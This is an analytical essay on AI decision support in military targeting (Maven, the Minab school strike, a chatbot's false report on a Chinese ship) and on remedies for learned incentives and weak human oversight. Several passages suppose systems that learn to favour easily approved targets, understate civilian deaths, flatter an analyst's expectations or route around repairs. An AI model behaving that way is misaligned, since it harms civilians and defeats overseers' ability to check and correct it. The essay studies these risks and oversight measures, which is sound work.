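The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for people and vehicles with the help of computer vision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an early case that became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

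The vehicle was carrying three men. Barakat, who survived, said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The other two died, and Barakat lost an arm. It isn't public how long the commander had or what else he saw. The software may have been accurate even if the men were labourers, because detecting a vehicle doesn't identify the people inside. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

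Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is headed by a comparison that readers could easily mistake for proof. According to Manson, the military brought Maven to Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side:

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
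|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The change from 1 strike in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be chance, because with so few strikes the difference of about 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points.

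Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia by designating part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe, and lower-ranking officers could approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and writes that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

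The comparison casts doubt on the claim by Maven's supporters that the software made strikes precise enough to reduce total civilian deaths, because these figures show that deaths rose. The figures don't show that Maven caused the rise, or that deaths would have been lower without it. An assessor could learn more by comparing the months after the rules were loosened but before Maven arrived with the months just after it arrived, though there might be too few strikes to support a conclusion. Comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules would be better still, but that requires the Pentagon's records.

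Manson reports that the first Maven models were less than 30% accurate at detecting objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%, though those figures may not apply to Somalia. The increase in strikes fits what Maven's owner wanted, because its goals included finding more targets faster. Palantir, which now makes the software, told Airwars and The Intercept that the software is critical to protecting civilians in war.

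### Minab: how a school stayed on the target list

By 2026, Maven had grown into the Maven Smart System, which also ranks targets and suggests how to strike them. The system had included Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images analysed for The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016.

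According to the Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance while American planners prepared for the war. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were struck within 24 hours. A Bloomberg investigation found that Maven had recommended the school's site as a target for the first day, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

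Reviewers saw a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) record that still classified the building as a military facility. The DIA maintains the military's main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes the database as a 1980s system that depends heavily on manual updates and whose replacement is years late. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its record.

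Commanders did receive a more general warning. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about old intelligence. Common Dreams adds that senior officers received messages stating that the information was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said the officers went ahead for "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists for the start of the war.

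Unlike the Patriot crew, they weren't reacting to an attack. The target was a building, which couldn't move, and the United States and its ally chose when the war would begin. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people normally review such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If a check of recent images and public sources took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or two eight-hour shifts each for about 31 analysts. Checking only the targets with old records would take far fewer analysts.

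The Pentagon may not have had enough qualified targeting staff. One of the Post's sources said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working with US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017.

### What a reviewer could have checked

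Evidence that the building was a school was easy to find. The Post found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* mentions blue and pink walls, a painted sports field and the school's years-long presence online. According to Albergotti, a scan of Iranian business listings also found the school.

The age of the intelligence may explain less than it seems to. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, well after the wall went up. If so, even the old images should have raised doubts when examined carefully. But Albergotti points out that a reviewer who didn't compare them with still older ones had little reason to suspect a change.

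The military also had specialist teams for this kind of check, which confirmed that targets were military and helped list the schools and religious sites that forces must not strike (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by 90%. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the Minab site. American doctrine also includes an optional procedure, target vetting, for testing the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

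A legal review would probably not have caught the mistake. Just Security notes that a military lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would have had the same false information as everyone else. Signatures from several reviewers can look like independent checks even when all the reviewers relied on the same database entry.

### How many people died

Published death tolls differ, though all the sources that give a breakdown agree that most of the victims were children:

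| Where the figure comes from | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media in March, as The Washington Post reported | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Just Security | At least 165 |
| A UN fact-finding mission, as EconoTimes reported | 157, including 123 children |
| O'Connor, in late November | 156, including 120 children |

The UN mission's figure is probably the most reliable of these, since it comes from an outside investigation. Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. The UN mission found that two hit the school, while Just Security describes three strikes, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the children. Commanders had another chance to stop the attack if they could have reassessed the target between missiles, but not if they had programmed all the missiles in advance.

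### Were people or the software to blame?

Semafor and Bloomberg seem to disagree about the cause. Albergotti's sources for Semafor, including former military officials, blamed the people who had analysed satellite photos and built the target lists over many years. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it could have compared far more images or searched the internet. According to Klare, officials likewise told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be responsible.

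Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the military's internal review, agreed that the records were wrong but said that some CENTCOM staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

Both accounts can be true, because people made the original mistake and Maven could have passed it on in a form that made the target look recently checked. Just Security writes that the software may have given the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". Albergotti is right that the military could have found the school by running a check with AI, but the system it did use recommended the site.

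Bloomberg's account deserves somewhat more weight on how people used the software, because its sources had taken part in the review and Semafor's article appeared less than three weeks after the strike. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and overconfidence is hard to measure from interviews. The military could test for overconfidence by checking whether reviewers opened the original images less often for targets that Maven had recommended than for similar ones that people had nominated. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list, so commanders might have struck it without Maven too, though they might have had more time to check a shorter list.

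Several conditions for effective oversight failed together. Commanders had causal power, since they could have removed the site or delayed the strike. They lacked epistemic access to the 2019 note because the tool was unconnected, but they did receive alerts that their information was unreliable. If CNN's sources are right that commanders ignored those alerts to save time, their intentions also failed, because they gave too little weight to the people who might be in the buildings. Analysts below them may have lacked self-control because they had too many targets.

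The false classification was a plain error. Bypassing the warnings served the owner's aim of producing a long list quickly. Neither account describes a learned incentive or a goal of the model's own.

### The unpublished inquiry

The public can't settle these questions because the Pentagon hasn't released its findings. A preliminary inquiry concluded in March that American forces were responsible for the strike on the school, though Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reported that investigators still didn't know who had failed to verify the data. President Trump had suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have hit the school. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

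An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress, but CENTCOM kept it. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders had also not ordered the usual third stage of a damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the intelligence about a strike. Sources told him this was unprecedented for such a prominent case. An American official responded that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the need to examine failures going back years had caused the delay.

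In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them. The elections took place on 3 November, and the findings were still secret on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

The missing report also matters legally. Human Rights Watch (2026) stresses that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Just Security concluded that relying on such old data violated this duty, but that a mistake of this kind falls well short of the intent required for a war crime. It also considered commanders unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the wrong classification. The ignored alerts that CNN later reported are relevant here,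 but they concerned old data in general and, as far as is known, didn't identify the school. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### More AI checking

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and adopted stricter procedures for refreshing old targets.

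This sensibly addresses the part of the failure that a computer could have prevented. A comparison with public maps might well have flagged the Minab school, and it also provides some independent evidence, as long as the software doesn't rely on the same outdated database.

However, Maven can't correct the authoritative databases, so an error that someone catches in Maven may reappear in another list. The officers who approved the first day's targets reportedly had warnings already, and a better alert won't help if a commander can dismiss it as easily as the old ones. CENTCOM could test whether better alerts help by planting errors in exercises, but it has published no results from such tests.

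Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. He also warned that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up a familiar error, in which nobody challenges a false assumption.

### The Chinese ship

Another AI error during the Iran war came closer to causing a conflict between nuclear powers. It nearly led the U.S. to intercept a Chinese ship, but someone caught it in time, according to four anonymous sources cited by CNN. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's account.

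An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

The report reached officers in a familiar format, apparently with no sign that its central claim came from a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their information came from, but that AI makes it much easier to feel confident without knowing.

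How long the officers had isn't public. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) confirms that they called off the operation. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was actually carrying. No official has publicly disputed the story, but the Pentagon and the commands that reporters contacted didn't respond.

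In this case, the overseers had causal power and used it. They lacked epistemic access while they relied on the report, and regained it when they opened the sources. Officials probably examined this operation more closely than the Minab school because it was a single, obviously dangerous operation, whereas the school was one of more than 1,000 targets that day. CNN found no common military standard for verifying AI-produced information, so another unit might not have checked the sources.

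The evidence supports the explanation that the chatbot simply made an error. Sycophancy is also possible if the analyst seemed to expect nuclear parts, but nobody has published the analyst's questions. Investigators could test for sycophancy by giving the chatbot the same intelligence twice, once with the original question and once with a neutral one.

### Why Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012, but it wouldn't have required a special review of the software in either of the last two cases. The 2023 version requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them.

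Under the directive's definition, an autonomous weapon both selects and attacks its own targets. Maven can only recommend targets, people decide which ones to attack, and a Tomahawk missile flies to the target they have chosen, so neither Maven nor the missile meets the definition. The directive also sets requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, including functions that point out possible targets to an operator, but a separate planning program like Maven isn't normally considered part of the weapon.

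Cooper said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if that is true of every strike, it only shows that a person formally approved each one. The directive also distinguishes systems by whether a person makes the final decision, so a system can go without senior review because a person approves each target, however little that person knows. Patriot in auto-fire mode is much closer to what the directive covers, although the directive exempts some systems that defend against sudden missile attacks from senior review.

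Other rules apply to decision support. The law of war requires attackers to verify targets, and Just Security cites American targeting doctrine that requires current data and a review of all available intelligence. The Pentagon also has general principles for responsible AI. These rules govern people's conduct, but they don't require anyone to measure, before the military starts using a system, whether reviewers catch its errors.

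Similarly, Bot Mutiny notes that negotiators in UN talks define autonomous weapons as systems that both select and strike a target, which leaves out Maven. A treaty that kept this definition would not have covered the Minab strike.

### Has any targeting system learned the wrong objective?

None of these cases shows a targeting system acting on a learned incentive. The two worries in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's memo, about easily confirmed targets and understated civilian deaths, therefore remain reasonable hypotheses.

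A program that simply copied the database would be enough to explain the Minab strike, since it would have listed the school. The strike could also look like the result of a system that gained from quick approvals. Such a system would probably favour fixed buildings with long-standing official labels, as the school had, because reviewers have little reason to question them. But no public source establishes that anyone trained Maven on approvals.

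Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. That is the militaries' aim, but a system could learn a similar incentive if developers scored it on how many targets it produced. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. At that stage, such a system could keep its numbers up by accepting weaker targets. Commanders under the same pressure might also lower their standards, so a decline in the quality of targets wouldn't show whether the system or the commanders had caused it.

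Investigators would need to know what Maven's developers trained it on and how they chose between versions to tell these explanations apart. They could then run several versions on the same past intelligence, with the same settings. If later versions ranked easily approved targets higher without any gain in military value, and nobody had asked for that change, a learned incentive would be the best explanation. If the rankings stayed the same while commanders approved weaker targets, the change would be in the commanders' decisions.

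Testing the second worry, that the system understates civilian deaths, requires reliable counts after the strikes. Investigators would compare these counts with the system's estimates to see whether the estimates became too low as developers tuned the software. They would first have to set aside cases where an outdated record made the estimate far too low, as presumably happened in Minab. The data for this test come from the kind of detailed review that, as of early July, CENTCOM had not ordered for the school.

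## How to restore control, and when to withdraw the system

If investigators found that a targeting system had learned to favour easily approved targets, its owner could change how it learns, change how people check it, or stop using it. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove a learned incentive but have tested most of them only in simulations.

### Giving the system less to gain

The simplest remedy is to score the system on results from a shorter period, such as a single day's clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measures the resulting loss of engagement among simulated users. A recommender trained on long-term engagement scored 7.49, while one that considered only the next choice scored 5.71, about 24% less.

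The short-sighted recommender still moved users' preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. Showing people more of what they already like can change their preferences even when the system isn't rewarded for the change. Choosing between versions of the system each month can still reward later results.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping for that problem. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a feed in 20 cities and moves every version to a new city each day. A version that shows sensational posts loses clicks today, and the version that arrives tomorrow gets the benefit. Context swapping worked well in the unit tests, except when small groups of learners were compared very often. Those learners still showed the unwanted behaviour up to 20% of the time.

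Context swapping failed in the simulated news service, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later explained why in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). At first, swapping slowed the recommenders' learning, so users' interests drifted less. Eventually it made the recommenders more accurate, so they showed people the same topics more often and users' interests drifted more.

### Ignoring one route to a higher score

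Farquhar and colleagues propose choosing something the system shouldn't use as a means to an end, such as a reader's political views, and giving the system no credit for gains made by using it. The designers predict how those views would have developed under a harmless default policy, then score each action as if the views had developed that way. The engineers in the two-day example did much the same when they counted only the clicks the reader would have made with unchanged tastes.

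In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new score takes the long path, because it gets no credit for moving the person. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. A feed trained this way could likewise adapt to a reader who became interested in politics for reasons of her own, unlike a feed tied permanently to her original tastes.

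Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger's simulated news service. Users' interests drifted less, accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15% longer. But the method needs a simulation of how people would have changed under the default policy, because experiments alone can't establish this over several steps. It also makes a system safe only if the system's ordinary behaviour does little harm. Even random recommendations caused some drift in the simulated news service. A feed with no incentive to change a reader's views may still radicalise her if the posts she finds most interesting happen to have that effect.

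### Penalising changes in what people want

Carroll and colleagues instead predict a recommender's effects on users before anyone releases it, and penalise the ones that look suspicious. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender.
2. Estimate how the same users' preferences would have developed if they had received random recommendations.
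3. Train the recommender to choose items that suit users' current preferences, their original ones and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations.

In the simulation, engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, while the combined score for all three sets of preferences rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The training rewarded that combined score, so its rise is unsurprising, and the size of the drop in engagement is the more useful result.

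Those figures come from training with direct access to the simulated users. When the researchers instead trained the recommenders on the learned model of users, as a real company would have to, the penalty raised the combined score from 3.36 to 15.52. An assessor who relied on that model would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but estimated the worse one's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

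Ashton and Franklin object that random recommendations are a poor standard, because the method also penalises changes people welcome. They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. They concede that a system could get round this by changing what people wish they wanted. Penalties therefore make most sense for changes few people would agree to, and a company would have to ask its users which those are.

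### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

An AI forecaster can gain by influencing events only if people see its forecasts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes hiding a small random share of the forecasts and scoring only those. An automatic process compares the hidden forecasts with what happens, and no human reads them. The system then scores best by predicting what would happen if no one saw its forecast.

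They tested this on forecasts of profits at 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the system forecast 6, the profit was 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast would have had to be 10.5 to come true. The system's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones never did, because it predicted what profits would be if nobody read the forecast. Most investors would want to know what profits would be after the forecast was published.

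For warnings, though, the right question is usually what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, we want people to act on a forecast of danger and so prove it wrong. The bank in the earlier example would be safer with a forecast of what depositors would do if the newspaper printed nothing.

The method's drawback is that someone has to go without the hidden forecasts. A hospital that makes 50 forecasts a day and hides 1% of them gets one score every two days. Each forecast must also answer a question whose answer someone can check, so to score a forecast about a treatment, the hospital must try the treatment while the forecast stays hidden. Staff can't ask a second copy of the system in the meantime, since its answer would influence them instead.

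### Advisers without a stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more thorough redesign called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goal. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over the plausible theories. If the evidence about a building fits a military depot and a school equally well, and a strike would have a 10% chance of harming civilians if it is a depot and a 90% chance if it is a school, the system should report 50%. An ordinary system might settle on the depot theory and confidently report 10%.

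*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to train such a system. Developers would record most text as a claim that someone made, so that the system learns to explain what people say without imitating it. They would never reward the system for the effects of its released answers, or use those effects to choose between versions. That rule would remove many of the learned incentives described so far, but it would also forbid ordinary commercial practices, such as keeping whichever version customers like best.

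The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and the training never rewards that. The proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data, deliberate misuse, or agents that someone builds around the predictor. The proposal lacks a finished method for sorting the data. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying techniques only on small, specialised problems. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

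### Changing the work of oversight

None of these changes would have corrected the record that listed the school in Minab as a military building. Even a system with no incentives of its own can be wrong, so people still need a realistic chance of catching its mistakes.

One improvement is to give reviewers evidence that the system didn't select, and to check that they use it. A form could ask for a fact that appears only in the original file, such as the date of the latest photograph. Answering takes longer than ticking a box that says "I have checked the file", but it is harder to do without opening the file.

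Adding a second reviewer is another way to restore control. If one reviewer catches 30% of the errors, two equally good reviewers working independently would catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. They would also wrongly reject about 4% of correct recommendations instead of 2%. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because errors that one person misses are often hard for others to catch too. If both reviewers use the same misleading summary, or the second sees that the first has approved the case, there may be almost no gain.

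Reviewers also need protection when they object. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants overseeing automated grading could choose how they worked, but felt less in control because they doubted who had the right to decide. An organisation should therefore state in writing that an objection pauses the case, and specify who will settle it and by when. It can also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that rejections aren't the only decisions that create paperwork. In the earlier example of the judge, reducing her extra personal loss for a wrongful release from 6 to 1 would raise the highest risk at which she releases a defendant from 10% to 20%.

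These measures work only if people have time for them. Ten reviewers who each spend seven hours a day checking cases, at six minutes a case, can check

10 × 7 × 60 / 6 = 700 cases

If the system issues 1,000 recommendations a day, the reviewers must either spend only 4.2 minutes on each or leave 300 unchecked. The organisation could hire five more reviewers or limit the system to 700 a day. If it wanted two people to read every case, the limit would be 350. The software should enforce the limit by holding back further recommendations. People should write the rule for which cases go first, because a system that gained from approvals could otherwise fill the 700 places with cases that are easy to approve.

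Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, say that when nobody sets a limit, people approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the system, or change its settings without permission, for example to let it handle more decisions automatically. Hill and Gerras instead conclude from this that human approval will be a dangerous bottleneck in fast wars and that armed forces will probably end up removing it. Their argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles and much weaker for strikes on fixed targets like the Minab school.

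### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for it. He found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. In one experiment, also described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

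Green's larger objection is that promising oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about a tool that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to consult it as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that such a tool is useful only if it can change sentences, so it needs to be good enough to do that.

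Oversight can also shift the blame to the people using the software. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. According to Green, the chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the suppliers had decided to use the software.

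Green proposes that a public agency should have to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. The agency would first show that the use doesn't violate basic rights, that the decision suits an algorithm, and that the algorithm is reliable. It would then test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the work. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could refuse approval. If an algorithm needs frequent human correction, Green says the agency should improve it or, failing that, stop using it.

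Several replies accept much of the criticism. Sterz and colleagues call the research mixed, citing work on designs that help operators and cases in which operators did find errors. The position paper *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls oversight a necessary safeguard, even though current rules make doubtful assumptions about human judgement. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note that people have many roles besides correcting mistakes, and that different roles need different rules. A benefits officer, for example, may explain a refusal or treat a claimant with respect.

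Green's proposal has practical problems too. Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight can create an illusion of control, but note that standard tests may not capture how people and software interact in real workplaces. A long approval process could also delay a tool that would make fewer mistakes than the officials it assists.

The evidence supports Green's view that whoever relies on human oversight should first have to prove that it works. Reviewers' detection rates vary so much between tasks and groups that nobody can assume a good one, and a trial with seeded errors costs far less than a failed benefits programme. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for a similar requirement in European law while the Act was still a proposal. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that oversight always fails, and Green himself accepts oversight where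 trials show that it helps.

### Why it is hard to stop

Even when an organisation decides that a system is doing harm, its staff may no longer be able to do the work without it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 study, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before and after it was introduced.

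The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lost skill is only one likely explanation for the doctors' decline in performance. Patients were not randomly assigned, so those examined without the software after it arrived may have differed from earlier patients. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors more tired or rushed. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it beforehand, which suggests that something besides skill had changed. The study doesn't show whether the doctors' performance recovered.

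Still, a hospital that might have to switch such software off should find out how well its doctors work without it. Regular sessions without the software would measure their skill and help preserve it. The way the software explains its advice may also affect that skill. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that people can learn from an assistant whose explanations address the mistakes they are likely to make.

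Competition is another obstacle. A company that accepted the 30% loss of engagement in Carroll's simulation might lose users and advertisers to rivals that didn't, even if every company would prefer that they all made the change. A rule that applies to all of them removes that disadvantage. No authority can easily enforce such a rule between armies at war.

Institutions also reorganize around the software. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) begins with reports that an Estonian team was designing an AI to decide claims of up to €7,000 and clear a backlog. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that the project existed. If a court did use such a system, it might hire fewer judges, shorten its deadlines and require claims in a format the software could read. Switching the software off would then bring back the backlog, with fewer judges to clear it.

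### Losing control gradually

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power or even wanting to:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse orders.
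2. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions need people less, so ignoring what people want costs them less. Elections and laws may remain, but with less pressure behind them.
3. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich through AI can press for favourable laws, for example, and AI-made media can make those laws popular.
4. Each step benefits whoever takes it, so no single step looks like the one to refuse.

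States that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since their rulers depend less on taxing citizens and are often less responsive to them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he doubted this would happen if developers could, at little extra cost, make each AI do what its user intends. People could then ask their AI advisers how to protect their interests, and the advisers would warn them about the danger. He was more concerned that a small group might deliberately use AI to take power. Another objection is that people can keep influence without working. Pensioners, for instance, have savings and votes, and politicians court them.

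Kulveit and colleagues respond to the point about advisers by arguing that people may understand a problem and still be unable to coordinate. A company may learn from its AI that automation is weakening everyone's bargaining power and still automate because its competitors will. This is plausible, since competition often works like that, but societies have also restrained competition with labour and environmental laws. The argument is a reason to watch for lost influence early, while people can still pass such laws, but it isn't evidence that the loss is inevitable. The advertisers who gave up their choice of audience and placements are a small example of the pattern, though they can still take their money elsewhere.

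In November 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies argued about whether people should hand decisions over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees expect people to give superintelligent AI the power to make decisions, and believe that in many cases they should. The article also cited earlier comments by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, each publicly supported keeping humans in charge, though neither mentioned Anthropic.

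Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI that drives a car is very different from one that governs a society. Axios stood by its story.

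Amodei's distinction is sensible, but many decision-support systems fall between his two examples. Ranking one building as a target is a task, but ranking every target in a war comes close to setting policy. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could hand much of government over to AI one task at a time. Wang and Altman's position has a similar gap, because a person can be formally in charge of a system yet catch almost none of its mistakes.

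### Repair, restrict or withdraw

An organisation should decide in advance what would make it stop using a system, before it has a backlog to clear or revenue to protect. It can start by estimating how many wrong recommendations get past its reviewers:

errors that get through = number of recommendations × share that are wrong × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day. The system's recommendation is wrong for 10% of them, and hurried reviewers catch 30% of the errors, so 70 get through. Without the system, caseworkers would make mistakes in 6% of claims, or 60 a day. So the office would be better off without the system than using it as it does now, provided it has enough caseworkers.

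If the office limits the system to 700 claims and gives reviewers six minutes for each, they might catch 60% of the errors, leaving 28. Caseworkers who decide the other 300 claims unaided would make 18 mistakes, for a total of 46. In this example the office should restrict the system. (A fuller calculation would also count correct recommendations that reviewers reject, and give more weight to the errors that do the most harm.)

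| Decision | When to choose it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The assessor knows the cause, a remedy has worked in a trial, and people can undo any harm that happens in the meantime | Make the change, repeat the tests by a fixed date, and restrict or withdraw the system if it fails them |
| Restrict | Review works for some kinds of case, or up to a certain number | Use the system only within those limits, and have people decide the rest without it |
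| Withdraw | More harm gets through than would occur without the system, and neither repair nor restriction changes that | Stop using it and go back to a method that staff have practised |

The repair has to match the cause. If the cause is a plain error, correcting the records fixes it. If the harm comes from the owner's aim, managers have to change their targets, and if they won't, a regulator or court has to act. If the system has learned an incentive, engineers need to change the score or the way they choose between versions, and they should stop retraining on the old score in the meantime. If tests suggest that a model has a goal of its own, the owner should withdraw it from serious decisions, because a model that finds another way to reach its goal when one is blocked may also find a way around the repair.

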